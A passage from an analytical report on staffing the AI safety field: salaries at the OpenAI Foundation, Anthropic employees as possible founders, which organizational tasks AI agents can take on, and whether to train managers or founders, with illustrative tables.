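Some funders already pay at the higher level. OpenAI Foundation's *Chief of Staff, AI Resilience* offers $244,000 to $336,000, and its *Program Officer, AI Resources* offers at least two generalists $220,000 to $300,000. A small research organization may not be able to match a rich funder's salaries, and could lose its chief of staff to a job that pays twice as much.

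The foundation's most prominent appointees already worked in AI, so they are not evidence that money attracts managers from other sectors. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs its resilience work, co-founded OpenAI and moved from the company in March 2026, according to Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. Lennart Heim, who leads the AI resources team, and Paul Christiano, who joined the board in September, were both already well known for their work on AI. If other employers recruit in the same way, higher pay will mostly move scarce people around within the field.

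However, three appointments are a poor sample, and famous people are more likely to make the news. Apollo's personnel manager came from outside the field, and the career program at the Centre for Effective Altruism had accomplished professionals waiting for introductions. Better pay could persuade more such people to apply. An employer could test this by advertising the same post at two salaries in successive rounds and comparing how many experienced outsiders reached the final stage.

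Higher pay also makes commitment harder to judge. Some employers interviewed in 2026 thought anyone willing to accept the field's salaries had already shown some concern for its aims. Accepting a $300,000 salary is weaker evidence of that concern, so employers would have to rely more on work tests and references.

#### Rich employees as founders

Sales of Anthropic shares may bring the field people as well as money. The company has about 5,300 employees, and Pollard reports that many will become millionaires as they sell. Someone with several million dollars can afford to lead a nonprofit on a modest salary, or to spend a year on an idea before asking for a grant. If one employee in 100 left to do either, the field would gain about 53 potential founders and managers, more than the ten managers a year from outside in the earlier illustration.

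Many of them have a reason to stay until they can sell their shares, so any such movement would probably begin in spring 2027. Some would come from Anthropic's own safety teams, which would then need replacements. An organization whose founder still owns Anthropic shares might struggle to convince the public that it can assess the company fairly.

### What can AI agents do already?

AI agents can carry out many steps of a task without help, such as reading invoices, entering them in the accounts and writing to a supplier about one that looks wrong. The division of work below is a judgment based on the tasks themselves, because a trial in one organization would not settle the question for others.

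| Role | Agents can do most of this | Agents help with this | This still depends on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Drafting budgets and grant applications, building a first version of software | Comparing plans, finding gaps in a pitch | Winning the trust of funders and first employees, choosing a direction |
| Research lead | Writing code, running routine experiments | Looking for errors, suggesting the next experiment | Deciding which questions matter and which results to believe |
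| Research manager | Tracking deadlines, summarizing meetings | Commenting on drafts | Noticing that someone is unhappy, settling a quarrel |
| Operations staff | Sorting invoices, scheduling interviews, booking travel | Preparing accounts and contracts, screening applicants | Approving large payments, dismissing someone, answering to regulators |

Some of the limits in the last column are legal. A charity's directors have to answer for its accounts, and an agent cannot take their place if the tax authority finds a mistake. Other limits depend on relationships. A former employer may tell someone they trust that a candidate was difficult to work with, but might not write that to an agent. Both kinds of limits could remain even if agents became much more capable. A research lead's advantage in judging results is less likely to last, because better models may learn to do that too.

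AI agents can speed up hiring without making good candidates easier to identify. An agent could read all 670 applications for the special projects post in an afternoon. But AI-written applications reveal little about the applicants, however carefully an agent reads them, so the employer still needs someone who can recognize good work.

Surplus told applicants in mid-2026 that building software takes more than coding, and that AI models still failed at product taste, visual design, distribution, sales and marketing. Surplus has an interest in saying this because it offers help with these skills, and models have improved since then. Even so, a founder with a working product may have no users.

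#### Experienced people benefit more

People interviewed by MATS Research in late 2025 said that senior engineers were far more effective with AI tools than junior ones. Senior engineers noticed when an agent had designed a program badly and corrected the design, while junior engineers often accepted the program and somebody had to rewrite it later.

The same probably applies to operations. If an agent setting up payroll treats an employee as a contractor, an experienced administrator will notice the mistake, but the three founders with $600,000 might miss it. Agents may therefore let one good finance specialist serve several organizations before they let a founder manage without one.

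Few charities have better access to AI than the OpenAI Foundation. It wants its chief of staff to be an "AI-native operator" who helps a small team move faster. It is also preparing to give grantees access to work done by AI systems, and OpenAI Foundation's *AI Deployment Engineer* describes a role helping nonprofits choose or build suitable tools. Yet OpenAI Foundation's *Head of Talent* is listed alongside vacancies for an accountant, an accounting manager, a grants officer and a director of grant operations. The foundation may need fewer of these people than it would have in 2023, but it evidently still needs some.

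### Will agents make managers scarcer or less necessary?

The answer depends on whether agents speed up research more than they speed up judging it. The research lead described earlier has 15 hours a week for supervision and spends three on each of five researchers. Suppose each researcher produces one result a week. The other figures in this table are invented.

| | Results per researcher each week | Lead's hours per result | Researchers per lead | Results per lead each week |
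|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Agents mainly speed up experiments | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 9 |
| Agents speed up judging as well | 3 | 0.5 | 10 | 30 |

In the second row, the lead gets through almost twice as much research but can supervise only three people. The organization then has to find more leads or employ fewer researchers. In the third row, one lead can do the work of two, which eases the shortage of research leads.

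#### If research becomes easier first

The people MATS Research interviewed mostly expected something like the second row. They thought that within two to five years, organizations would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work. Most of the technical organizations expected Connectors, who create research directions, to become more valuable within two years as AI agents took over more of the daily experiments. MATS also reported growing demand for Amplifiers to manage projects across organizations and turn technical work into policy.

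These forecasts date from late 2025, so the two years end in late 2027. Employers can see how their own teams are changing, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly agents will learn to judge research. MATS expects the forecasts to be right in direction but says they could change.

Losing junior posts would also reduce the supply of new managers. In the earlier illustration, 40 of 500 researchers became managers each year, and ten managers left. If agents replaced half of the researchers and the rest became managers at the same rate, there would be only 20 new managers a year. The number of managers would then grow by 10 percent a year instead of 30, just as each manager's judgment became more valuable.

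#### If small teams can do what large ones did

Redwood's first paper on AI control took two or three people about four months, and agents should make such teams more productive. If five people with agents could do what the imagined organization of 20 does now, they would hardly need a research manager, a recruiter or a head of operations. The founder could direct the research and leave most of the paperwork to agents and an outside accountant.

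The effect on demand for founders depends on how many people the field employs. If it employs 500 people, shrinking the average organization from 20 people to five raises the number of organizations from 25 to 100, so the field needs four times as many founders. If it instead does the same amount of work with 125 people, it needs the same number of founders as before and far fewer managers. With so much new money on the way, the field seems more likely to add organizations than to cut staff, and its main shortage would then be of founders rather than managers.

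Small teams would not suit some work, such as METR's assessments inside AI companies. Agents can help with the documents, but the companies will want to know which people are responsible.

### Whom should the field train now?

If research becomes easier first, training programs should spend less time teaching people to run experiments and more time teaching them to choose questions and spot false results. Those skills take longer to teach and test. Employers told MATS Research that three-month projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who did well only under close supervision. Organizations would also have a reason to keep some junior posts that AI agents could fill, because future leads come from those posts.

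If small teams become the norm, it would be more useful to invest in people who can start something and handle several kinds of work with AI agents than in a course for managers of large departments. Funders would need to support many more first attempts, and founders would need someone outside the team to tell them when the research is going wrong.

Training time matters under either forecast. Suppose the field will need more managers for only the next five years. A capable manager from another sector who learns the field in three months can help for nearly all of that time, while a new graduate who needs three years of practice can help for two. This favors recruiting experienced people now and giving current researchers small teams to lead. Programs for beginners make more sense if the need will last longer, or if the programs quickly place people in jobs where they can learn from an experienced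 manager.
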